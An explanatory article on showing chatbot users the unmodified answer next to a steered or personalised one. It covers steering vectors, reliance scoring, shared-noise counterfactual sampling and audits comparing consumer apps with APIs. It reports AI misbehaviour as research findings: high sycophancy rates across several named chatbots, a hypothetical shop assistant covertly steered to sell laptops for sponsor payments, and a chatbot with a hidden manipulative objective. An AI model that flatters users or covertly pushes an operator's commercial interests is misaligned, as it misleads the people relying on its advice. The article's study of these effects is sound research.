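# Showing Users an AI Model's Unmodified Answer and Its Effect on Trust Calibration

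## What an unmodified answer is and how trust calibration is measured

Companies that run AI chatbots rarely show users a language model's output unchanged. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. The company may add standing instructions, a profile of the user, a fact-checker, an advertiser's requests or a safety filter. An intervention is any such change to the model, its input or its output that alters the answer the user receives. The delivered answer is the one given with the intervention in place, and the unmodified answer is the one the same system would have given to the same request without it. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable that system is. It is not known whether seeing the unmodified answer improves this match or only confuses the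 user. No experiment seems to have tested such a display on its own, though researchers have studied several related displays.

Suppose a man tells a shop's AI assistant that his six-year-old laptop now runs for an hour on a full battery, and asks whether to replace the battery or the laptop. The delivered answer recommends a new laptop. A link below it opens the unmodified answer, which recommends a new battery at a tenth of the price. The shop may have told the assistant to recommend new laptops because a manufacturer pays the shop for each one it sells, in which case the unmodified answer is the better advice. But the instruction may instead have come from an engineer who noticed that the model kept recommending batteries for laptops too old to receive security updates, in which case the unmodified answer is the worse advice. The customer sees the same two answers either way, so he can't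 tell from them whether it is wiser to buy the laptop, buy the battery, or find out more first.

### Where interventions act

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of adapting a trained model by what the engineer alters. Fine-tuning alters the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Steering alters the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer, and leaves the weights unchanged. In a common version, the engineer runs the model on opposed prompts, takes the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and adds that direction at chosen layers while the model writes. Prompting alters only the input. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) adds another place to intervene, near the end of the process: the logits, which are the scores a model assigns to every candidate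 for the next word.

Part of the model's input is the operator's instructions, which the user normally doesn't see. Another part is personal data, such as earlier conversations or a stated occupation, which the system attaches to the request. The operator can also change the output after the model has finished, using a program that rewrites a false sentence or a safeguard that replaces the text with a refusal.

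How easily anyone can produce an unmodified answer depends on where the change is made. If the operator edits the output, the unmodified answer already exists as a draft. If the change is an instruction, a profile or a steering vector, the operator can switch it off and run the model again to generate a second answer, though two runs differ anyway because a model picks its words partly at random. Ostermann and colleagues use the term "reversibility" for how easily a change can be undone, and they count full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. To undo it, the operator needs a saved copy of the earlier weights and must decide how far back to go. Training on human ratings of answers also changes the weights, and it is a good part of the reason chatbots follow instructions reliably. Without any such training, the model might continue the laptop owner's question instead of answering it. "Unmodified"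 therefore only makes sense relative to one named change.

### Ways of telling the user

The simplest disclosure is a notice that an intervention took place, without the unmodified answer. Highlighting marks the passages in the delivered answer that a person or program considers affected. A diff marks exactly which words differ between the unmodified and delivered answers, so it requires both. The operator can also offer the whole unmodified answer, either behind a link for users who ask for it or beside the delivered answer for everyone.

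A notice alone may have little effect. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for tracking trust while people use an AI system, a fixed warning at every flagged step had almost no observable effect on its own. This evidence is weak because an experimenter chose when to issue the other prompts and did not randomise them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) combined a notice with tags, highlighting and a summary to expose a chatbot's hidden objective. Their early prototype came close to showing an unmodified answer, with a panel beside the chat that held expandable examples of how an assistant without the hidden incentive might have replied. Twelve people tried the prototype in interviews. They rarely used the panel while chatting and found the amount of information overwhelming, so the team removed it. The panel also contained running counts and a list of every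 manipulative tactic so far, so this result does not show that the examples themselves were unhelpful.

An operator could also show something other than text. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) measured six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity, from a model's activations and displayed them in a chart next to the chat. In their experiment with 246 participants, the display improved people's predictions and evaluations of the chatbot's behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced their overconfidence. So ordinary users can benefit from information about the model activity behind an answer. However, the participants were judging the chatbot's character and did not have to decide whether to take its advice.

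Explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, uses a similar-sounding device called a counterfactual explanation. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) defines it as an explanation that shows how a change to the input would have led to a different outcome. The paper's chatbot, for example, suggests what patients at high risk of heart disease could change to lower their predicted risk. The laptop owner might be told that the assistant would have recommended a battery if the machine were two years old. An unmodified answer instead shows the answer the same user would get to the same question after the operator removed a change from the system.

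Bhattacharya and colleagues cite three purposes that Wachter and others set for counterfactual explanations: to explain a decision, to give people grounds to contest it, and to show them how to reverse it. An unmodified answer can help explain the delivered one, and it gives the customer something to cite in a complaint to the shop. It doesn't help him reverse the decision unless he can also switch off the intervention.

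### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, ships and factories. It begins with people who relied on machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues,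 2023) gives the opposite case of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who puts 70% trust in every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time is well calibrated on average, but her trust has no resolution, so she will accept the wrong answers as readily as the right ones. A further property, functional specificity, is the ability to trust one part of a system and doubt another. An unmodified answer could plausibly help with this, because the laptop owner might come to trust the model and doubt the shop.

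A rise in trust scores therefore improves calibration only when people had trusted the system too little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, scored each trust rating by its distance from the system's real performance. Their 418 British participants each rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions after receiving one of five introductions to the system. Only an introduction that exposed the model's limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. The set of 15 cases a participant received mattered far more than the introduction. Participants also had difficulty separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which makes it hard to measure the two with separate questions.

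Questionnaire answers also predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about false but plausible chatbot answers. Of those who used chatbots, 49% reported unchanged trust, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Ryser and colleagues interpret this as calibration that depends on context, and it may be, but a survey of this kind doesn't record whether the answers people trusted were correct.

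### Scoring reliance

Nearly half of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) score reliance by counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This method counts a person as relying on the AI even if they already had the right answer and the AI only repeated it, so the advice changed nothing.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a judgment before the advice appears and for a final decision afterwards, a procedure that 20 of the 22 studies share. Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the advice agrees with the first judgment. If the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whom he relied on, and if he abandons it he relied on neither. Two ratios describe the cases of disagreement that are left:

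$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to the right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first judgments kept}}{\text{all cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a person starts with the wrong answer and gets correct advice from the AI in 40 cases, and she switches to the correct answer in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. In another 20 cases she starts with the correct answer and gets wrong advice, and she keeps her answer in 8. Her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40, so she usually follows the advice even when it is wrong.

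If someone who cannot tell good advice from bad switches to the AI's answer with the same probability *p* whatever the quality of the advice, her relative AI reliance will be about *p* and her relative self-reliance about 1 − *p*, so the two add up to about 1. Always switching gives 1 and 0, and never switching gives 0 and 1. Only a sum above 1 suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad, and the person in the example, whose sum is 1.15, shows a little of this ability.

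Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice that was wrong in half of the cases shown. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without highlighting and 38.87% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 71.87% and 69.45%. The two reliance measures add up to 1.01 without highlighting and 1.08 with it. By this measure, the first group barely distinguished good advice from bad, and the second did somewhat better. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 and 4.40, so the trust questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

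Either ratio alone can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Anyone reporting only one of these results could have presented the examples as a success or a failure, depending on which they chose. Final accuracy can't replace the ratios, because it can rise without the user exercising any judgment. If the AI is right nine times in ten and the user seven, a user who always follows the AI gains twenty percentage points. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises the research literature for conflating reliance with decision quality.

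### Two answers on the screen

Both ratios assume that the user receives only one piece of advice. If a question has two possible answers, such as battery or laptop, and the delivered and unmodified answers differ, one of them must match the user's first judgment. Suppose the customer correctly thought "battery", the delivered answer is "laptop" and the unmodified answer is "battery", and he keeps his choice. This counts as self-reliance when scored against the delivered answer, but he may have been following the unmodified one. If relative self-reliance rises from 8 in 20 to 14 in 20 when users also see the unmodified answer, all six extra cases could be users following that answer.

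Suppose a participant wrongly thought "laptop" at first, the delivered answer agreed with him, and he corrected himself after reading the unmodified one. The scoring rule excludes this case because the advice matched his first judgment, so it would leave out the people whom the display helped in this way.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, faced a related problem when they gave people advice from three or five AIs at once, and they redefined reliance as following the majority. That definition doesn't work for two differing answers, which have no majority. A more promising measure is how often the user ends up with the right answer on questions where the two answers differ. The experimenter would have to include equal numbers of helpful and harmful interventions, since otherwise a user could score well by always picking the unmodified answer or always picking the delivered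 one. No such measure will work for much of what people ask chatbots. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and without one neither ratio can be calculated.

### Does the display calibrate or confuse?

One hypothesis is that showing users the unmodified answer improves their trust calibration. They see what the intervention did to each answer, which gives them a reason to follow some delivered answers and reject others. The hypothesis predicts that users will better distinguish the answers they should follow from those they should reject, so the two ratios will rise together, or one will rise with little drop in the other. Average trust could rise or fall. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) provides some support for this mechanism. In that study, eight people first read explanations of a model's predictions and then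 steered the model's internal components themselves. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded, and one called the exercise "a kind of verification of my hypothesis". Everyone completed the two stages in the same order, so steering may not be the cause, and participants' statements about their trust don't measure whether they relied on the right predictions.

The rival hypothesis is that the display confuses. Users get two answers, no means of ranking them and more to read. On this view discrimination stays where it was or gets worse. Reliance may become haphazard, or it may shift in bulk towards more trust or less. Invented figures, which continue the example above and score everything against the delivered answer, show how the possible results would differ:

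| Result of showing the unmodified answer | Switches to right advice | Holds firm against wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered answer alone, for comparison | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 1.15 |
| More trust | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 5 of 20 (0.25) | 1.15 |
| Less trust | 22 of 40 (0.55) | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 1.15 |
| Better-placed trust | 32 of 40 (0.80) | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 1.50 |
| Haphazard choice | 24 of 40 (0.60) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 1.00 |

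Less trust is not always safer, though people often worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) tested more than 300 medical professionals on diagnostic tasks and found that ignoring good advice was both more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice, so a display that made such users even warier would do harm.

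Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the calibrating hypothesis in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications, and some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. Mishra and colleagues expected these participants to get better at accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. Instead, these participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions.

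The same could easily happen with an unmodified answer, and it would be less justified. The delivered and unmodified answers come from the same model and share most of its errors, so if they agree, the user learns that the intervention made little difference but almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

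## A steered model and its unsteered answer

An operator can switch off activation steering and run the same model again, which seems to make steering the easiest intervention to undo. But a model picks its words partly at random, so the second answer would probably differ from the first even if the steering had no effect. A user who sees both answers can't tell which differences the steering caused.

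### How steering works

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests a common kind of steering vector, the average difference between a model's activations on examples with and without some behaviour. The model computes in successive stages called layers and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a program adds this vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

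$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive steering strength brings out the behaviour, a negative one brings out its opposite, and zero gives the unsteered model. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with such a scale, from budget to luxury. When asked where to eat dinner, the chatbot suggests chain restaurants at the budget end and Michelin-starred ones at the luxury end.

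Steering a model too strongly makes its text worse. Bo and colleagues tested five open models and found that the expressed preference closely followed the steering strength, but quality dropped outside a range that differed from model to model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), answers scored 49.3 for coherence under steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the same behaviour in the prompt, and steered answers often strayed from the question. Steering can also affect outputs it wasn't meant to change. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering meant to suppress social stereotypes did so in models before fine-tuning, but afterwards it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

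Consumer chatbots run on fine-tuned models, so this last result supports showing the unmodified answer. An operator could truthfully tell users in a notice that it has steered the assistant to avoid stereotypes. But it could not tell them that the steering also removed something useful from a particular answer, because it may not know.

### Three levels of causal claim

A statement about what the model would have answered without steering is a causal claim. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) sorts such claims into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

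Suppose the shop from the laptop example has steered its assistant towards selling laptops. A customer asks whether a new battery is worth buying, and for simplicity the assistant answers only "yes" or "no". The shop might find in its records that customers receive "no" more often on days when the steering is on. This association could have another cause, such as the shop switching the steering on in the week when the oldest laptops came in. To measure how much the intervention lowers the share of "yes" answers on average, the shop could run a thousand requests with the steering and a thousand without. The customer, who received "no", is asking a counterfactual question about whether he would have received "yes" if the steering had been off at that moment and everything else had been the same.

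Running the model again without steering does not show a user what it would have said in place of the steered answer they saw. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that an intervention only lets a researcher draw new outputs from the changed model, unrelated to the output already observed. Finding the unsteered counterpart of a particular answer requires removing the steering while keeping everything else the same, including the random draws used to generate the answer.

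### A two-word example

Suppose the unsteered model's logits, its scores for the next word, are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no", and the steered model's are 1.4 and 1.6. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}} \approx 0.73 \qquad\qquad P_{\text{steered}}(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{1.4}}{e^{1.4}+e^{1.6}} \approx 0.45$$

If the shop draws one answer from each model independently, the two answers differ when the unsteered one is "yes" and the steered one is "no", or the reverse. The chance of this is 0.73 × 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.45, or about 52%.

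Ravfogel and colleagues use a different but equivalent way of drawing a word, the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate the program draws a random number, the noise, from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. It adds the noise to the logit and picks the word with the largest sum. Over many draws this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Its advantage is that it separates the model's part (the logits) from the part played by chance (the noise), so the same noise can go through both models. An unmodified answer made in this way is a shared-noise counterfactual. Three invented draws show how it works:

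| Noise for "yes" | Noise for "no" | Unsteered sums | Unsteered answer | Steered sums | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 and 1.1 | yes | 2.3 and 1.7 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 and 1.9 | yes | 1.7 and 2.5 | no |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 and 2.2 | no | 0.9 and 2.8 | no |

The unsteered model answers "yes" unless the noise favors "no" by more than 1.0, while the steered model answers "yes" only if the noise favors "yes" by more than 0.2. Their answers differ when the noise falls between those limits. This happens 28% of the time, which is the difference between their probabilities of answering "yes", 0.73 and 0.45. In these cases the answer always changes from "yes" to "no", the direction in which the shop steered.

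A display that draws the steered and unsteered answers independently shows a difference in 52% of cases, nearly twice the 28% that the steering accounts for. The remaining differences are due to chance, but the display makes them look like effects of the steering. In 12% of cases, it even shows an unsteered "no" beside a steered "yes", which wrongly suggests that the steering led the model to recommend a battery. Two draws from the unsteered model differ 39% of the time, and two from the steered model differ 50% of the time. A customer who compares the steered answer with a fresh unsteered one will therefore see a disagreement hardly more often than if they compared two steered answers.

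Long answers make this worse, because two runs of hundreds of words will almost never match word for word. Many of those differences are harmless rewording, but chance also affects the substance. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots each of 1,000 accounts of a personal conflict three times, in a new conversation each time. A judging model then classified whether each answer was sycophantic in one of three ways, such as softening criticism that the user deserved. For about a quarter of the combinations of chatbot, account and type of sycophancy, the three verdicts were not all the same. Some of that variation may come from the judging model.

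Turning off the randomness does not solve the problem. If both models always pick the word with the highest logit, the unsteered assistant answers "yes" and the steered one answers "no". The customer then sees the two answers differ every time, although steering moved the probability by only 28 percentage points.

### Recovering the noise

An operator can store the random noise used to sample the steered model's answer and reuse it with the steering off. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same idea to compare models, sampling from a small and a larger version of the open-weight model Llama with the same noise. If nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues' method, hindsight Gumbel sampling, can work backwards from the text to noise that could have produced it.

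The steered model produced the customer's "no", so the sum for "no" must have been the largest. The program first draws a plausible value for that sum, say 2.5. It then draws a sum for "yes" from a distribution cut off at 2.5, which keeps it below the sum for "no", and gets 1.7. Subtracting the steered logits from these sums leaves noise of 0.9 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes". Adding this noise to the unsteered logits gives 1.9 for "no" and 2.3 for "yes", so the unsteered answer is "yes". For a longer text, the program recovers the noise at every token, then uses it to generate text from the unsteered model, starting from the beginning. If the new text is longer than the old one, the program draws fresh noise for the extra tokens.

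But many different noise values could have produced the same "no". Another recovery might give a winning sum of 2.8 and a losing sum of 0.9, as in the last row of the table, where the unsteered answer is also "no". In this example, 51% of the possible recoveries lead to an unsteered "yes" and 49% to "no". An operator who kept no record can therefore tell this customer only that the steering is about as likely as not to have changed his answer. If the steered answer were "yes", the operator could say that steering hadn't changed it, because every recovery leads to an unsteered "yes".

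A diff of two long answers can be hard to read even when both are generated with the same stored noise. The program assigns the noise by token position, so once one answer has an extra word, the noise no longer lines up with matching points in the two answers. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the texts closer. It recovers the noise behind students' essays and uses it to generate improved versions that still resemble the originals. The noise is multiplied by an adjustable factor, and a larger factor gives a closer resemblance. This suits a teacher who wants an example that the student can follow, and an operator might like it because it would shorten the diff. But it would also make the display less accurate, because a model running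 normally doesn't multiply its noise, so the resulting text is not what the model would have written.

### Changes nobody intended

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to test how much common interventions change beyond their intended targets. They gave a model the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, let it continue for up to 25 tokens, recovered the noise and replayed it through the altered model. They used 500 sentences for each pair of models, working with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, which are small and old by current standards. The interventions included steering towards honesty, steering the gender of the people described, instruction tuning, and MEMIT, a method used here to edit a single fact in the weights. Hardly any of the sentences related to these targets, so an intervention that affected only its target would have left nearly all of them unchanged.

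None of the interventions changed only what it was meant to change. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance (the amount of editing needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length) of 10–15%. The others changed more. Steering towards honesty, for example, replaced the name of one music album with another. Instruction tuning replaced one false biography of an academic named Richard Grosh with another. The original said he was a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the counterfactual said he was a politician. A user who saw both versions might reasonably conclude that one was true and the other was the result of tampering.

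Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at sentences the intervention was supposed to change. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals replaced Paris with Rome, and the rest still had Paris. Where the city did change, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder from a Bernard le Gendre to a Pope Hadrian. A diff would mark all three changes, though the engineer had aimed only to change the city.

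Edit distance doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a changed fact, so these figures don't measure how many differences would matter to a reader. They do show that shared noise removes only the differences due to chance, leaving both the change the operator wanted and its side effects. Users would need help telling these apart, since only the intended change is evidence of what the operator was trying to do.

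### The counterfactual depends on the noise model

So far the noise has been Gumbel noise, but the model's probabilities don't require it. Two sampling procedures can give exactly the same probabilities but lead to different conclusions about what would have happened in a particular case.

How often the steered and unsteered answers differ depends on the sampling method, though an example needs at least three words to show this clearly. Suppose the unsteered model has probabilities of 50% for "yes", 30% for "no" and 20% for "unsure", and the steered model has 30%, 30% and 40%. A simple sampler draws one number between 0 and 100 for both models and uses it to pick a word from a list. If the list runs "yes", "no", "unsure", the unsteered model answers "yes" up to 50, "no" up to 80 and "unsure" above that, while the steered model switches at 30 and 60. The answers differ when the number is between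 30 and 50 or between 60 and 80, which is 40% of the time. If "no" is moved to the front of the list, both models answer "no" up to 30, and they differ only between 60 and 80, or 20% of the time. Sampling with shared Gumbel noise instead gives 25%. Running the two models, however many times, can't show which figure is right, because each model's probabilities are the same under all three methods.

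Ravfogel and colleagues give two reasons for preferring Gumbel noise. The result does not depend on the arbitrary order of a list, and the method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an answer changes only to a word whose probability has risen relative to the original word's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. If it picked A and a change then raises A to 0.7, it should pick A again. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice if every word's score gets independent noise from the same distribution and the word with the largest sum is picked. They took that assumption from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, and they acknowledge that other stable procedures exist.

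An operator is better placed than a researcher to work out what the model would have said without steering, because the operator can replay the sampling procedure its software used. But the result may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the vocabulary, which is not what the customer was asking about. A claim about frequencies, such as "Without the steering, about 73 in 100 answers to your question are yes, and with it 45", avoids this problem because it is true under any noise model. It describes the effect of the intervention across many answers rather than on this one, and the operator has to generate many answers to make it. For a customer deciding whether to buy a battery, it may well be more useful than a single unsteered reply.

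### Which answer counts as unmodified

The operator must also decide what to leave in place when it turns off the steering. An obvious candidate for a baseline is the same company's model accessed through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to send requests from their own programs. The API usually omits the instructions, memory and safety layers that the company builds into its consumer app, so the model can appear unmodified.

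The measured differences between the two are large. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from four models through both channels and recorded how often each was sycophantic, combining several kinds of sycophancy:

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

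The API answer isn't reliably more honest than the app's. The apps were more flattering in the first three rows, but DeepSeek was more flattering through the API. Klem and Peters told each model about the same conflict twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both parties of blame. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the app. In an older comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) also found GPT-4o more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 about equally so in both. A user who took the API answer for the model's real opinion would sometimes be choosing the more flattering version.

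A gap between the steered and unsteered answers can also appear without warning. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores for how strongly chatbots endorsed pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026 the API score was still 75.0, but 13 of 15 web runs scored 0, so something had changed on Grok's website that users could not see. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (35.7) than through the API (15.0). The operator has to generate the unmodified answer at the same time as the delivered one, because an answer generated months earlier would not be a valid comparison.

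Shopping advice, which the laptop owner wants, also varies. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that 19.0% of Gemini's answers in the app combined three or more types of source, compared with 69.9% through the API.

None of these audits isolates a single cause. Companies generally do not reveal which version of a model answers in the app, so *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) could only match each app to the closest documented API model. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which deals with health questions, adds that researchers using an API cannot fully recreate the consumer environment. The API answer therefore differs from the app's answer by an unknown set of changes. An unmodified answer should differ by only one named change, but only the operator can produce it. This is awkward for a user who doubts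 the operator, because the company that steered the answer also supplies the evidence of what steering did.

An honest operator must still choose which influences to remove, and whether to remove them from the whole conversation or only the latest answer. The shop may be using both a steering vector and a sponsor's instruction. If it switches off only the steering, the "unmodified" answer still carries the sponsor's influence, and the customer may mistake that influence for the model's own view. The label should therefore name what the operator removed. By his fifth message, the customer is also responding to four steered answers, and an unsteered conversation might have gone somewhere else. The practical course is to keep the conversation as it happened and remove the steering from the latest answer only. This shows how steering changed that answer, but not how earlier steering affected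 the customer's questions.

### What people do with steering they can see

Several teams have built interfaces that show ordinary users how steering works, and their experiments are the closest evidence on how people would react to an unsteered answer.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 Americans to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. The team had computed directions in the model's activations for eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, using the same subtraction that produces a steering vector. The system measured how far the activations at the end of a participant's instructions pointed along each direction, but did not use the directions to steer the model. Half the participants saw these scores in a circular chart before chatting, and the other half saw only definitions of the traits.

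Before the chart appeared, all participants predicted how their chatbot would score. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the team could analyse, counting the two ends of each scale separately. The chart raised people's trust in the chatbot but did not lead them to revise their instructions more often. Nothing in the experiment indicates that this trust was better placed. The predictions came before the chart, so they can't show whether it helped, and the team compared them with the activation scores, not with the chatbot's behaviour. The scores also tracked some traits better than others. When the team tested them on instructions written to express a trait at five different levels, the levels explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A poor measurement could therefore have raised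 a user's trust. The same researchers' later experiment, described in the previous section, did find better predictions.

Bo and colleagues let people control the steering. Fourteen participants planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with four chatbots. The first was an ordinary chatbot that they could influence only by typing. The second had a slider for the strength of a preference. The third showed them pairs of answers generated at different strengths and set the strength based on their choices. The fourth adjusted itself according to how satisfied their messages sounded. The correlation between people's stated preferences and the content of the answers was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the paired choices, 0.26 with automatic adjustment and 0.11 with typing alone. The last two correlations were not statistically significant. Some of the slider's correlation is to be expected,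 since people could set it to the preference they had just reported.

Despite this better match, participants did not rate any of the steered chatbots significantly differently from the ordinary one on satisfaction, sense of control or willingness to use it again. Bo and colleagues note that every participant's favourite was a steered version, but this is less striking than it sounds because three of the four chatbots were steered.

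The paired choices are similar to showing users an unmodified answer, because people saw two versions of an answer that differed in steering. The comparison didn't always help. One participant's choices led the system to infer a strong preference for budget gifts, and the participant then spent the conversation asking for more luxurious ones. Bo and colleagues attribute such failures to having only two or three rounds of choices. Chance may also have contributed, because if the system draws the two answers independently, a person may prefer one for a reason unrelated to its steering. In the interviews, several participants wanted to see and correct what the chatbot had inferred about them, though one felt judged by it.

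The closest thing to a direct test is Mallavarapu and Gu's (2026) experiment with *DimSteer*, a writing tool. For each request, the tool generates 30 drafts, finds the main ways the model's activations vary across them, and makes sliders for up to three of these, with names such as "Formality" or "Urgency". The user sees the unsteered draft when the sliders are in the middle. When the user moves a slider, the tool writes a steered version, and a diff can mark what changed from the unsteered one. Sixteen people revised texts both with the sliders and by typing instructions.

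Thirteen of the 16 participants opened the diff while using the sliders, and nine kept it open throughout. Participants also noticed side effects, or at least didn't rule them out. Their median agreement that the sliders changed only what the labels described was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, not reliably above the midpoint. Mallavarapu and Gu conclude that people actively checked what the steering had done. They may be right, but 11 of the 16 also opened the diff when they were typing instructions and had no steering to check, so much of the interest may have been in seeing any revision marked. All 16 found the sliders less mentally demanding than typing instructions. This at least suggests that a diff against the unsteered draft needn't overwhelm people, although its effect can't be separated from that of the sliders because both versions of the tool had the diff. Mallavarapu and Gu measured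 effort and control, but not trust or reliance. They couldn't have scored reliance, because an announcement to colleagues has no correct degree of formality.

In all three experiments the users had some say over the intervention. A writer who has moved a slider towards "Formality" knows what the change was for and can judge whether it worked. The laptop owner doesn't know why the shop steered its assistant, and he can't learn the reason from the unsteered answer.

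No published user experiment appears to have shown people a steered answer alongside its unsteered counterpart and measured whether they then follow the right one. Such an experiment would need a control group that sees two steered answers, one of them falsely labeled as unsteered. If trust changes as much in this group as in the group that sees a real unsteered answer, the change comes from the label and chance differences between the answers rather than from the effect of steering.

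## Google's link to unpersonalised results, and personalised chatbots

Google Search has offered users a link to its unmodified output since late 2024. The modification is personalisation, the use of stored data about a person to alter what the system shows them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Buttons For* (2024) reported the link on 5 December. A signed-in user who searches for laptop batteries may find the words "Results are personalized" at the bottom of the page, followed by a link labelled "Try without". Clicking the link shows the results without personalisation and changes the footer to "Results are not personalized".

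### What the link changes

The link adds a code, pws=0, to the search. Search Engine Land's *Google Search makes it easier to search without personalization* reports that this code had worked since at least 2009, so the new part was offering it to people who had never heard of it. A Google spokesperson told the site that the change helps people get "an accurate understanding of whether their results have been personalized" and lets them explore the other version, but didn't mention trust in the statement.

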